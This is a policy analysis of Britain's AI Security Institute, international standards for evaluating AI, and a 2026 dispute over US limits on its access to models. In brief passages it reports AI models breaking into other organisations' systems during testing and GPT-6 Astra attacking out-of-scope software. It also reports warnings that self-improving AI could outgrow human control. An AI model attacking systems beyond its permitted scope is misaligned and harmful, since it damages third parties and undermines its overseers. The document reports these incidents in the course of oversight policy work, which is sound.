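The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the meeting, urged the network to work towards agreed standards, starting with companies' safety frameworks. In these frameworks, a developer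 explains how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Many companies had promised to publish one, but there was little agreement on what it should contain.

The network began with joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score. A later exercise covered more languages.

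The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes tests that Britain, Singapore and Japan led, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The participants focused more on how to test agents than on which model did best. The exercise was useful preparation for an agreed method but did not produce one.

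In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* that the new name reflects an emphasis on rigorous and comparable testing. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had earlier that year. This probably made it easier for the United States to stay involved. Governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure it, though they will then tend to avoid the question of what to do about the results.

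US CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego that month. The AI Security Institute reported that network members there increasingly agreed on the core principles of evaluation. NIST (2026), the measurement agency that houses US CAISI, wrote that the emerging consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft guide to automated tests. It added that US CAISI would continue to promote American interests in the network.

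### The first agreed method

The network completed its first agreed guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It covers choosing a test, setting it up, running it and finding faults in it.

At least one of the network's recommendations comes from AISI, which had published a protocol for capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers usually try many ways of wording a task, and they can end up choosing wording that happens to suit the particular questions they are using. The network therefore recommends AISI's three-way split of the questions. Testers use two to five questions to get a feel for the model's behaviour, about 70–80% to refine their approach, and the remaining 20–30% only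 for the final score.

A team with 100 questions might explore with 3, refine with 72 and save 25 for the end. If it instead tried 40 wordings on all 100 questions and reported the best score, some of that score would be luck. A wording that did well on the first 75 by luck would have no such advantage on the last 25. But a score based on 25 questions is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points for a model that gets about half of them right. The network therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

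Nine countries and the EU now recommend a procedure that AISI wrote down, which is real adoption. But the network says its guidance builds mostly on the American draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to that guide at almost every stage. Britain coordinated the work and supplied some of the content. The United States, the network's largest member, wrote most of the material the guidance builds on, even though its institute has a small fraction of AISI's budget.

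The guidance also leaves out most of the work AISI is best known for: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests that need expert judgement, and studies of how much a model helps a novice. The simulated attacks on company networks would count as tests of agents. Nor does the guidance cover how to interpret results, including how high a score is too high. A year after the joint exercise on agents, the members still had no agreed method for testing them, although the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents are their next priority.

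Other members are shaping that agenda too. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test when money is short. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* described AISI as respected in Washington and Brussels, but also reported an expert's doubt that any single outside evaluator could set global standards, a doubt that the network's first guidance supports.

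AISI also works with individual institutes. In July 2026, AISI and US CAISI published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which they found was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), covers coordinated evaluations, possible staff exchanges and work on technical standards. The joint assessment is better evidence of shared methods than the partnership, because the two institutes had to agree on how to produce a joint result.

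### How a proposal becomes an international standard

The network's guidance is advice from one group of governments. A formal international standard involves many more countries and takes longer, commonly about three years. At ISO, a national standards body (in Britain, the British Standards Institution) usually proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must support it, and in a large committee at least five must promise to provide experts. Those experts write a draft, which the national bodies discuss and revise. In the main vote on the finished draft, two-thirds of the participating countries must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

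Fort also points out that ISO and IEC wait for their members to propose subjects, and that they charge for most of their standards, which may put off a small evaluator or a poor country. She compares three groups of countries that safety institutes could work through to get round some of these problems. She judges each by how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it has.

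| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries on the ISO and IEC committee for AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how models reach their answers |

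Fort thinks institutes should use all three, each for different standards. The existing network is close to the first, though it lacks Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul Declaration, and has gained Kenya, which did not. The network took 20 months to agree its first guidance, which is faster than ISO but not obviously "high" responsiveness when a new generation of models arrives every few months. It also started with the easiest kind of test. Safety thresholds, Fort's example for this group, would be much harder to agree on.

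Governments have also acted on incidents without waiting for a joint text. In October 2026 three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that the practices drew on existing American guidance and on the experience of US CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Fort had suggested incidents as a subject for the United States and China to address together. Any international standard on incidents will now have to compete with an American document that the leading developers already have.

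### A British code that became a European standard

Britain has turned a national document on AI into a formal standard. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system, including secure design, records of where training data came from, and safe disposal of the data when the system is retired. Officials took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and public bodies from well beyond the EU. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, about eight months later.

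DSIT's cyber security policy officials drafted the code with the NCSC, basing it partly on guidelines that the NCSC had published with American and other partners in 2023. AISI did not write the code, but it is easy to credit AISI by mistake because it was part of DSIT at the time.

The officials who did write it followed a route that had worked before. In 2018 the government published a code for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and toys. ETSI turned that code into a specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. Britain later made some of the standard's main requirements law, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords, and Singapore used the standard in its security labels for household devices. So a mid-sized state can write the first draft of rules that others use, even when its market is too small for it to impose them.

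The AI code's influence has not gone as far. A European standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, and for the standards that support the AI Act, the EU turned to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The code was also easier for other countries to adopt because it deals with protecting AI systems from attackers, a subject in which security engineers had decades of experience. AISI mostly studies whether the models themselves are dangerous, a question on which much less is settled. A standards committee would find it much harder to agree on how many simulated attacks a model may complete than to agree that a company should know where its training data came from.

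In October 2026 AISI began trying to develop more of this material with industry. It set out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and said that agreed practices could "later inform formal technical standards". The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also states that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Agreeing on practices is the usual first step towards a standard, but nobody else is obliged to turn them into one.

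The safety case, a practice AISI has promoted, may already be spreading. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. AISI began publishing on safety cases for AI in August 2024 and later released a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous cyber capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents, ideally as rigorous as safety cases, before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

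AISI probably helped to make safety cases familiar in AI, but OpenAI could easily have reached the same position without it, particularly after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. OpenAI refers to aviation and nuclear power, where the practice is well established, and Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s.

### Traces in foreign law

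The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the most important place to look for AISI's methods, because companies use it to show that they comply with a binding law. An appendix to its safety chapter requires a developer's evaluations to be internally valid (the test is sound in itself), externally valid (its results hold outside the laboratory) and reproducible (other people can repeat it). Almost any scientist would agree with these requirements, so their presence in the code is little evidence of AISI's influence.

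The one citation that exists is in the NAAIMES guidance, which refers to the appendix of the EU code, published a year earlier. So on this point the institutes drew on European rules. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code and also leads the international scientific report, for which AISI provides the secretariat. He could have carried ideas from one to the other, but he had strong views on AI risk long before AISI existed.

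Other European references to AISI are about how it is run. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu admired its headhunting trips to California and its unusually high pay, and warned that the EU would lose talented people to AISI if the EU recruited in the ordinary way. Copying AISI's recruitment might give the EU better testers, but they would not have to use AISI's tests.

American states have referred to American bodies. A Californian bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits of the largest developers and told developers to consider guidance from the US institute and NIST. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. This gives AISI an opening, because developers in California would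 have to address any of its methods that became an international standard. But the law does not name AISI or any of its tests.

The published safety framework has a clearer British history. In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Seven months later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies formally committed to doing so, and four more joined afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published such policies by December 2025, and noted that the EU code and SB 53 now contain guidance on them.

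This is a plausible path from a British request to foreign law. But Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, a month before the British document, and METR had also been promoting the idea. Britain turned a practice of one or two companies into a commitment by many, which made it easier for legislators to require. Ministers and summit organisers did much of that work, some of it before AISI opened, and it depended very little on test results.

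A more basic obstacle to turning AISI's test results into law is that they can rule out a risk more reliably than they can confirm one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a thorough test finds a model can't do something dangerous, it probably doesn't pose that risk. But a model that can do it in the test isn't necessarily dangerous in practice, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon.

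Righetti therefore recommends starting with a result that would persuade policymakers to act, such as novices succeeding at the dangerous task in a controlled trial, and working backwards to a practical test. The French institute similarly advises evaluators to start by identifying the decision a test will inform. Until more tests are designed this way, legislators will probably prefer to require a published framework, which they can check without interpreting a score.

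Scholefield and colleagues go much further, proposing a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes would oversee audits of the most advanced models and could pause their development. The treaty, which remains a proposal, would give AISI's methods legal force in many countries at once and turn the institutes into regulators.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

In late November 2026 AISI had more influence on its own government than at any time since Bletchley. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day. They warned that developers were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that as a result the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors said they were "highly uncertain", but thought AI's capabilities could outgrow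 people's ability to control it.

Burnham read out that conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and called the moment a dangerous tipping point. AISI was not the only influence on him. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and the previous week a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. According to The Straits Times, he said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Still, he showed that he took AISI seriously by quoting its findings to Parliament and changing his agenda for the G20.

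He asked other countries to agree on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street set out the same day:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good in areas such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

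The third is closest to what AISI already does. The second resembles duties that the EU and California have written into law, so it would mainly extend them to more countries. The first is the most important and the hardest to turn into a standard. AISI had just told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. A standard could require developers to look for signs that they were losing control, or to stop if they found them, but it could not yet specify a technique known to prevent loss of control.

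Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gave the summit's dates as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham conceded to the committee that the world couldn't wait that long to act. As a first step, the government promised that AISI would publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20 summit in Miami, due in mid-December 2026.

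That left about two weeks. On 3 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described the standards as work Britain would do with India and others, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. This suggests that there was no finished text yet. AISI could perhaps publish an outline in two weeks, based on the practices it had set out in October, but this would be only the beginning of a standard. The network's much narrower guidance took more than seven months from the San Diego meeting.

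Another document published that week could be mistaken for it. On 4 December, King Charles and representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic launched ten principles for responsible AI. The Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* attributes them to the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds international conferences. The principles, which include human control of AI and honesty "by design", are statements of values, and no tester could measure a model against them.

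### American opposition

President Trump's administration, which hands Britain the presidency, is the greatest obstacle to the compact because it opposes worldwide rules for AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. More than a year later, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report of an analysis by Politico, described the administration as still resisting international regulation.

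The same report said few people knew what form the compact would take, and that Burnham would probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One official spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing", and another person familiar with the plans said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain needed both the United States and China on board.

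The United States may be more willing to accept a voluntary measurement standard than a binding rule. It has stayed in the network of institutes and written much of the network's guidance, and US CAISI's mandate includes developing voluntary guidelines. So AISI could plausibly get American agreement on how to test for loss of control, as long as the text left each government free to decide how to respond to the results. The compact would then be weaker than Burnham's language suggests, though testers in more countries might adopt AISI's methods.

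The alternative is to agree a compact without the United States. The G20 normally works by consensus, but its Johannesburg summit in November 2025 adopted a declaration even though the United States boycotted the meeting and Argentina declined to endorse the text. A compact agreed in that way would not bind the US government, which has authority over most frontier developers. Its members could still require evaluations based on AISI's methods before companies sold models to their citizens. AISI would then have helped to write the rules, and the combined size of the members' markets would make developers follow them.

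## When access is refused, and whether legal powers would help

AISI can develop methods for other governments only if it has models to test them on. In September 2026 it lacked access to at least one of the world's most capable models, and it emerged that the US government had asked two developers to withhold others. AISI's staff, budget and reputation had not changed, so the dispute is good evidence that expertise alone does not secure access when the developers' own government objects.

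### American control over who sees new models

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in the New York Times. At the start of August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique" and, according to ITPro's *Reports*, said Britain shared it only with the US. But by then Washington had begun to decide who could use new American models.

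In June the White House issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. The same month it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shut out foreign users. OpenAI's latest models went only to a small group of American organisations that the administration had approved, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

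In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the administration was also choosing who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. These programmes give selected organisations access to the companies' strongest cyber models. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed.

The British government's approach to technological sovereignty relied on leverage, the idea that a country can be strong in one part of a technology without owning all of it. AISI fits that idea well, but Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, doubted that leverage would be enough. Less than two months before AISI lost access to a model, she warned in the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked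 "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners".

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners, which did not include AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times, said that Anthropic had given the model to similar American organisations and that this was the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

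Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that the government had a say in the decision, although Anthropic did not say that the government had told it to exclude AISI.

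AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the matter that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model, the letter said, according to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. De Zoete also said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted by Mint.

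He had a point about capabilities. The leading developers are often close together, so a test of one company's model gives a rough idea of what its rivals' models can do. The test is much less informative about how a rival's model behaves or how well its safeguards work. Even two models from the same developer can differ a lot in these ways. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing GPT-6 Astra also doesn't give AISI specific flaws in Mythos 5.1 to report to Anthropic.

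On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy. According to Business Standard, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, while other officials in London played down the request's likely effect.

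The report came at an awkward time for Andy Burnham, who had met President Trump in New York two days earlier and had spent the week promoting AISI as an "honest broker" between countries. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision, and Narayan announced the restored access in a speech the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, a figure others have repeated, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Washington made its request at some point before the Politico report, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph report.

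### Washington's reason

A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This aim is reasonable because a model that is good at hacking can find flaws in software that banks, hospitals and governments around the world use. Whoever has the model first can learn of those flaws first. A government might want to repair its own systems before even a close ally starts looking for flaws, particularly if the testers work with the ally's intelligence agencies, as AISI's testers do.

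The official also said that review by the US had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is harder to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before OpenAI released it in early September. American agencies may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before the release, in which case the same rule would have applied to both companies and only the timing would have differed. Alternatively, the US government may have tightened its policy after Astra or applied it to Anthropic first.

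A simple rule that the US reviews models first doesn't explain the refusal of Mythos 5.1 either. American organisations were already using the model when AISI was refused access, so the US government had presumably had its chance to examine it. The stated reason makes more sense if the US government also wanted time to repair American systems. Such repairs could take months, and in that case an ally might have to wait long after the review was over.

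Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request with several models the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can test it as an ordinary customer, but without a head start or access to versions without safeguards. The loss over a few weeks was therefore probably modest, but making such a rule permanent would have returned AISI to something like its position in 2024, when it tested most models after their launch.

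### Why access came back

British accounts credit British diplomacy for the reversal. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it. In his speech, Narayan mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had brought together leading AI developers. Narayan is not a neutral judge of his own lobbying, but the talks did take place in the weeks before the reversal.

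The administration's views may also have been changing. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, described the decision as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement is weak evidence about AISI, because a government can want more information from its own companies without wanting to share their models with anyone else.

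A third possibility is that the American reviews had ended. Developers had been asked to wait, so access could resume without anyone changing their mind. This would explain access to the models that Washington was reviewing in September, but it doesn't fully explain the Telegraph's account, in which developers could again share new models with AISI before release.

Reuters got no immediate reply from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic, so there is no American explanation to compare with the British ones. Lobbying probably at least brought the decision forward. AISI's expertise gave ministers something to defend in those talks, and American developers had reason to want its help. But AISI had the same expertise on 1 September as on 12 October, and that expertise had not been enough to keep the access.

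Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that when Britain relies on another country's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. But he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. His caution about permanence seems justified, since Washington had intervened in foreign access several times in about four months.

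### What AISI has received since

Narayan named only one model in his speech, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not list all the models AISI was testing and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Google had its own agreement with AISI and was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so access to Argon is poor evidence that those two had resumed sharing.

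There is better evidence for OpenAI. The hardened-network results published in December included GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model AISI had tested in September. Astra was tested with its safeguards disabled, which would normally require OpenAI's help. This shows that the two were working together again, but not that AISI had Astra before its release.

It is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. Access to a later Anthropic model would matter more in practice, since AISI mainly wants to know about future models. But if Anthropic never supplied Mythos 5.1, access resumed only for newer models, and "restored" overstates what happened.

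### The case for a legal power

People were asking for legal powers long before this dispute. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of data and AI on society, argued that voluntary access was too weak a basis for AISI's work. It wanted evaluators to have a legal right to access models and information about them, within a wider system of regulation that could act on their findings.

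The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried that year too, because of suggestions that some developers had not given AISI their models to test before release. Its report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish its reasons. This would have been an easy first step because it requires no new law, and a company that refused without a good reason might have been embarrassed into cooperating.

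In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that would set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. The committee found that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release that posed unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

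In November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed proposal, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models. It said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and that companies had no obligation to act when their assessment of a model differed from the government's.

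Companies have made promises about that last case. At a hearing of the same committee in October, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could pause the training or deployment of a model it controlled if AISI or the security services warned of a danger. Lord Booth-Smith, representing Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model from the market if either body presented convincing evidence that the model was unsafe. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men also warned they might be unable to switch off a model running on another company's computers.

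These promises are valuable but depend on access, because AISI can't present convincing evidence about a model it has never seen. The companies would also decide what counts as convincing. Byrne's committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

The proposals differ on who should hold the powers. The opinion piece in LabourList suggested turning AISI into the regulator. Byrne's committee wants a new regulator, with AISI supplying technical evidence and ministers deciding how much risk is acceptable. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a body that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release.

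The committee's design is better if the arguments for keeping testers away from enforcement are right. The regulator could order a developer to provide a model, and AISI could test it without having to threaten anyone. A narrower law could give AISI only the power to demand models, much as American crash investigators can demand evidence but cannot punish airlines. That would address the weakness that emerged in the autumn, but there would still be no duty to act on AISI's findings.

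### Where legislation stands

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the government told the Commons science committee that it would "shortly" publish a consultation and would give AISI a statutory basis, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

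A law could establish AISI without giving it the power to compel developers. The government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role". A law that did only this would make the institute harder for a later government to abolish, but developers could still refuse access.

By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, an opinion piece from August 2026, attributed this to fear that new rules would stifle the technology. It argued that the lack of rules itself burdened firms, which had to ask regulators case by case when they were unsure whether a use of AI was allowed. The same month Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider a law requiring testing before deployment if it seemed useful, but that he cared more about public safety than about the mechanism.

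After Washington's request became public, ministers had a much stronger argument for such a law, but they did not use it. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. When Burnham warned of a tipping point at the end of November, he asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help. 10 Downing Street said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill covers essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it does not deal with access to frontier models.

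One bill before Parliament concerns the most advanced AI systems. In September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban AI systems able to overpower or get round the authorities in ways that seriously damage national security, and would monitor and restrict the resources needed to build them. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

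In early December 2026, the government had no frontier AI bill before Parliament. Byrne's committee wants one in the next session, which means 2027 at the earliest. Ministers normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so a reply should come by mid-January. Until ministers commit to a date for a bill, the threat of legislation probably does little to keep developers cooperative, since they have heard it for more than two years.

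### What a power could cost

Growth is not the only reason for ministers' reluctance. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness argued that "static forms of regulation" might not suit such a fast-changing technology, and that the state should first build up its own expertise through bodies such as AISI. This is a good argument against writing test scores into an act of Parliament, but a weak one against a power to demand models. A law granting that power would not need to specify any test, so AISI could change its methods every month without the law having to change.

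A more serious worry is that companies would become less candid. A developer that must supply a model can supply only what the law requires. At present companies sometimes give AISI versions without safeguards, and their staff can explain what they think is wrong with a model. A statute could require companies to supply those versions, but it is hard to see how it could require an engineer to mention a half-formed suspicion. AISI would also have to know that a version existed before it could demand access.

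Still, a legal power held in reserve need not replace the voluntary system. A developer that cooperated would never receive an order, so it would have good reason to keep cooperating. The companies have also become less hostile to legislation. IBTimes UK reported that in November Dario Amodei of Anthropic published principles for AI laws that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators. A company that publicly asks for independent evaluation would find it awkward to become secretive once a government required that evaluation.

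Britain could also get new models later than other countries. If the law required a test before a model went on sale in Britain, a developer could release it elsewhere first, since a delay in a small market costs little. British businesses would lose some of the benefits, but the country would still face many of the dangers, because a criminal abroad could use the model to attack a British hospital. Parliament could avoid much of this by requiring developers to give AISI access but letting them sell in Britain before the results were ready. AISI would then sometimes report after the release, which is still better than not testing at all.

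The strongest objection to legal powers may be friction with Washington. The US government has told its own institute, US CAISI, to guard against burdensome foreign rules for American technology, and Britain recovered its access in October by asking for it. A British law aimed at a few American companies could damage that goodwill. If the White House responded by restricting AISI again, the institute would lose the access that the law was meant to secure.

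There are reasons to expect a milder reaction. The EU already has a similar power, and American developers still do business there. Washington is also moving towards stricter control of its own companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills in Congress would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The article says this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. An American government with such a law would find it hard to object to compulsory testing in principle, though it might still object to a foreign government doing it.

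### Four kinds of refusal

Whether a legal power would work depends on why AISI doesn't have the model. The table covers the case where British law lets a regulator order developers to provide models for testing and fine those that refuse.

| Why AISI lacks the model | Would the power obtain it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses but wants British customers | Probably | Naming the developer in public |
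| The developer leaves the British market | Probably not | Findings shared by another country's institute |
| The developer's own government forbids sharing | No, though it might help against an informal request | An agreement between the two governments |
| The developer uses the model only internally | Only in part, mainly for work done in Britain | Evaluators or auditors inside the company |

**The developer refuses but wants British customers.** The power works best here because letting AISI test a model costs the developer little. In the earlier invented example, a country with 4% of a developer's sales was worth $0.96 billion a year in profit. If supporting AISI's tests cost $5 million a year in staff and computing, the developer would give up about 0.5% of its British profit to stay. It would have a reason to leave only if it feared something else, such as the theft of its model or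 similar demands from fifty other governments.

A legal power would also cover companies that have never wanted to take part. That does not fit the events of 2026 well, because Anthropic had worked with AISI for years and was coordinating access with the US government when it stopped sharing its newest model. The alleged refusals of 2024 fit better.

An American developer could avoid a British fine by leaving the British market. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties, so a company with no staff, property or customers in Britain could ignore an order to give access. Leaving completely would be expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have offices in London.

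A developer may not have to leave Britain completely to avoid a legal duty. Anthropic kept selling other models in Britain but did not offer Mythos 5.1 there, so a law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1. Parliament could instead apply the duty to any company that does business in Britain, wherever it offers the model. The Bribery Act 2010 is a precedent, since it allows a foreign company with business in Britain to be prosecuted for failing to prevent bribery abroad. The duty would then apply to models like Mythos 5.1 unless the company gave up all its British business.

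The European experience suggests that the wording of a legal power matters. The European Commission could already enforce its power to evaluate models when Mythos 5.1 came out. If Anthropic's statement about organisations outside the US was literally true, the Commission did not have the model at launch either, so a strong legal power did not by itself give a much larger market earlier access than Britain had. This doesn't show that the power failed, because the Commission may not have asked for the model, or may have had no right to it, since the AI Act generally applies to models offered in the EU.

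**The developer's own government forbids sharing.** If Britain ordered an American company to share something that the United States had forbidden it to share, the company would have to break one country's law. Breaching American export controls can be a crime, and most frontier developers have their headquarters, computers and largest market in the United States. They would almost certainly obey the American ban and either pay the British fine or contest it in court. A sensible British law would probably excuse them, because punishing a company for obeying its own government would achieve very little.

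Politico described the White House's intervention in September as a request, which is milder than a ban. A British legal duty might have made a difference at that stage, because Anthropic could have told the White House that it was legally obliged to give AISI the model, rather than that it wanted to. But the administration had restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June and could have turned the request into an order. The duty would have helped only if the administration did not care enough to issue one.

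A written agreement with the United States would deal with this situation more directly. It could exempt AISI from restrictions on foreign access, or set a maximum time for an American review so that AISI would know how long it might wait for the model. The United States set a precedent in defence trade in 2024, when it exempted many military exports to Britain and Australia from its usual licences as part of the AUKUS security partnership. An agreement on AI would still depend on American goodwill, but it would be somewhat harder for officials to suspend than an informal understanding.

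**The developer uses the model only internally.** Developers use their newest models internally for testing and research before offering them to customers, and some models may never go on sale. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models under test, and AISI's directors have since warned that developers increasingly use AI to build their next systems. A power that applied only once a model went on sale would come too late for these risks. Byrne's committee therefore wants its safeguards to apply during development.

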